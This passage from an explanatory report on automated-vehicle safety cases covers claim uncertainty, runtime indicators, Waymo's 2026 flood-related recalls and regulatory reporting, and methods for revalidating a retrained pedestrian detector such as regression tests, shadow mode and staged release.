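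With D = 0.7 and K = 0.6, belief is 0.5, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.4. If a conclusion depends on several claims all being true, the method multiplies their belief values, so two claims with these values give a belief of 0.25. Engineers then challenge the most uncertain claims with counter-arguments and assign an indicator to any claims they cannot settle. However, if experts are confident but wrong about a claim, it gets a low uncertainty value and may never get an indicator.

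When an indicator crosses its threshold, someone has to find out why. The AutoDevSafeOps project wrote a program that follows the links from an indicator through the safety case to the evidence, and from there to the related failures, requirements and software functions. In the project's example, the indicator is the rate at which a construction zone assistant reports traffic cones that aren't there. The program saves a lot of searching, but it can only follow links that engineers have entered.

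*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes three phases for the safety argument itself. The argument starts as a general framework, engineers adapt it to a particular vehicle and domain during development, and they maintain it after release. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the threshold may be unrealistic, in which case the team recalibrates it. The argument may also have a gap, in which case the team changes its structure and, if other projects could have the same gap, corrects the general framework too.

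Loba and colleagues use the example of an automated truck that may drive on motorways but not in heavy snow. The team developing the truck has to show that it measures snowfall correctly, recognises when it has left its domain, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add the last claim only when they adapt the framework, to illustrate how a general pattern can omit an obvious step. Indicators for the truck include how often it fails to detect heavy snow and how often a minimal risk manoeuvre succeeds.

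The life cycle is a proposal, and the example contains no data from a real truck. Recalibrating thresholds is reasonable early in service, when many of them are guesses. But the team may also be tempted to raise a threshold every time the fleet crosses it, and the threshold would then no longer work as an indicator. An independent assessor could reduce this risk by requiring a safety reason for each change.

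### Waymo's cars and the flooded roads

On 4 April 2026, crews pulled an unoccupied Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, floodwater swept another empty car into a creek, where it stayed for four days, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo paused its service in the city. It also recalled 3,791 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

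NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The defect was in the step from recognising a dangerous condition to responding properly, the same step that Loba and colleagues add to their argument for the truck. A monitor that checked only perception could therefore have missed the defect.

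Waymo's interim remedy tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps. All affected cars had it by 20 April, according to NHTSA, while a full remedy was still in development. Keeping cars away from places likely to flood was a quick way to reduce the risk because it does not require retraining a network, but it works only if the operator knows in time where flooding will occur.

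In May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta, and several Waymo cars got stuck. Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads* reports that one of them stood in a flooded street for about an hour. Waymo said the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a warning, and that such warnings are only one of its sources. The passenger whose car drove into the church car park got stuck twice more. Her car entered a flooded road near a college at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars passed in the shallower one. The recall report limits the defect to faster roads, so her account, if accurate, suggests the problem was wider than the report described.

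The storm was a harsh test of the interim remedy, which evidently relied too much on forecasts. Checking the full remedy properly would require tests with real water at different depths, speeds and light levels, as well as replays of the recorded incidents. It would also require measuring how often the car refuses to drive through a harmless puddle. By the rule of three, showing that the car enters fewer than one in 100 impassable lanes takes 300 encounters in which it stays out every time. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week. If one trip in 100,000 meets such a lane, the fleet would need 60 weeks to reach 300 encounters, and those in the same storm would not be independent.

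In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and held up traffic, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This alone does not prove that a later fix had failed, because a car that correctly refuses to enter deep water can still block the street behind it. Preventing the original danger may therefore create a new one.

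American law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. The manufacturer must describe the defect and the remedy. Because Waymo had no full remedy at first, NHTSA required it to describe one later in an amended report. Manufacturers also report how many vehicles have received a remedy, but this number doesn't measure how well the remedy works. NHTSA does not have to test a remedy before manufacturers install it. A separate NHTSA order requires operators to report certain crashes of automated cars, within days if someone dies or goes to hospital. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to monitor approved vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

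None of these duties reliably reveals a miss that nobody noticed, because a manufacturer can report only what it knows. The duty to recall also depends on the manufacturer or the regulator judging that a pattern of incidents amounts to a defect. An effective fix also depends on how precisely they identify the cause. In the recall over motorway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, that the car failed to recognise the zone or that it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Training the detector on more traffic cones would help only with the first.

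### What survives an update

If fleet data show that the detector often misses people under umbrellas, engineers might retrain it with more images of them. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so the new version may also respond differently to cyclists, children and posters. In conventional software, a programmer can often show that a change in one module cannot affect another, but the detector has no such internal boundaries.

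AutoDevSafeOps measured how strongly performance can depend on the training conditions, using street scenes generated in the CARLA simulator under ordinary and changed conditions. A network trained only on the ordinary scenes recognised traffic signs almost 40 percent worse in the changed ones. After retraining on both, its accuracy rose above 90 percent. This is good evidence that retraining can repair a weakness in simulation. Before releasing the retrained network, a team would also have to show that it had not become worse at recognising any of the signs it recognised before.

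Part of the old safety case remains useful:

| Part of the safety case | After the detector is retrained |
|---|---|
| Driving domain, hazard analysis, scenarios | Keep, if the intended use is the same |
| Test images and labels | Reuse, with less weight if the team has tuned the network to them |
| Tests of brakes and tracker | Keep, if these parts and their timing are the same |
| Miss rates and known weaknesses | Measure again |
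| Evidence that camera and lidar miss different people | Collect again |
| Thresholds of the runtime monitor | Set again |

An update can make a neural network slower, which is easy to overlook. If the new network takes 50 milliseconds longer per image, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres further before it brakes. AutoDevSafeOps combined a traffic simulator with a timing simulator to find such delays before an update is installed in vehicles.

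Evidence about people whom both detectors miss is just as easy to lose. If engineers use lidar detections as labels to retrain the camera network, the network learns nothing about people whom the lidar misses. The combined performance of the two detectors could then get worse even if each one improved individually.

### Three ways to check a new version

The most thorough check is to repeat every test. For the camera detector in the small safety case, this means 66,000 labelled encounters without a dangerous miss. If the team releases a new version every month and wants fresh data each time, it needs 792,000 a year. Frequent releases also make it more likely that a bad version will pass. If twelve successive versions were all exactly at the tolerable limit and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one passed.

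A regression set is much smaller. It contains situations that earlier versions handled badly and others that must never go wrong, and the team runs it after every change. AutoDevSafeOps arranged its tests similarly, with quick ones immediately after a change and demanding ones mostly overnight. Regression tests can show whether an old fault has returned, but they are weak at finding new ones. If a new version misses one pedestrian in 100,000 that the old version detected, a set of 10,000 random encounters has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, and a set made of old faults may have no chance.

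The third method is silent operation, also called shadow mode. The new version, or candidate, runs in customers' cars and processes the same images as the released one, but does not influence the driving. In AutoDevSafeOps's approach, software checks whether each candidate meets its contract and by what margin. If a contract requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and the closest distance is 2.5 metres, the margin is 0.5 metres, while at 1.8 metres it is −0.2 metres. The car can switch off a candidate that violates its contract, and the manufacturer combines the margins from many cars. If the distance comes from the candidate's own perception, however, the check cannot detect that the car came too close to a pedestrian whom the candidate missed.

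Comparing the two versions directly avoids part of this problem. Let r be the probability that the new version dangerously misses a pedestrian whom the old one found. The new miss rate then cannot exceed

m_new ≤ m_old + r

The old detector's miss rate already includes pedestrians whom both versions miss, so people need to examine only the cases in which the versions disagree, and most images need no labels. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old detector misses at most one pedestrian in 44,000. If r is also at most one in 44,000, the new detector stays within the limit of one in 22,000. Showing that r is this low takes 132,000 encounters. With one encounter every 10 kilometres, 4,000 robotaxis each driving 300 kilometres a day would collect them in just over a day.

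For a complete car with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹, the same calculation requires 3 billion encounters, which would take the fleet 68 years. Each update would also use up part of the allowance, because the bound for the next version starts from the bound for this one. After a few updates, the team needs a new full test unless the comparisons also show how many old misses the new version has removed.

Silent operation also needs enough spare computing power in the car to run a second network. It works well for a detector that processes single images, but less well for planning, because the recording cannot show what would have happened if the new version had braked a second earlier. The encounters must resemble those that follow the release, so a comparison carried out in summer gives little information about how the new version performs in snow.

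AutoDevSafeOps combines these methods in ARTEMIS, a proposed life cycle for neural networks in service. When the monitor flags an unfamiliar input, the car discards the network's prediction and sends the data to a cloud database, along with the car's position, the time and the state of the sensors. Experts label the data, engineers retrain the network, and the manufacturer releases it in stages after renewed safety checks. Discarding a pedestrian detector's prediction could be a mistake. If the network detects a person in a carnival costume and the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar, the car should still treat the detected object as an obstacle.

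The project concludes that safe continuous software development for vehicles is possible. It developed more than 80 methods and tools and tried its process in four industrial use cases, including a demonstrator based on an automated vehicle. These results are substantial for the process of updating software, but they do not include pedestrian miss rates before and after an update. An assessor would need those rates to accept a retrained detector without a full test.

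A staged release limits the harm from a fault that every check missed. If 40 of the 4,000 robotaxis receive the new version first, they drive 168,000 kilometres in two weeks. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres would have an 81 percent chance of showing up in that time, while one that kills someone once in a billion kilometres would almost certainly remain undetected. ARTEMIS also keeps earlier versions so the manufacturer can return to one. The old evidence then applies again, as long as the streets have not changed since the team collected it.
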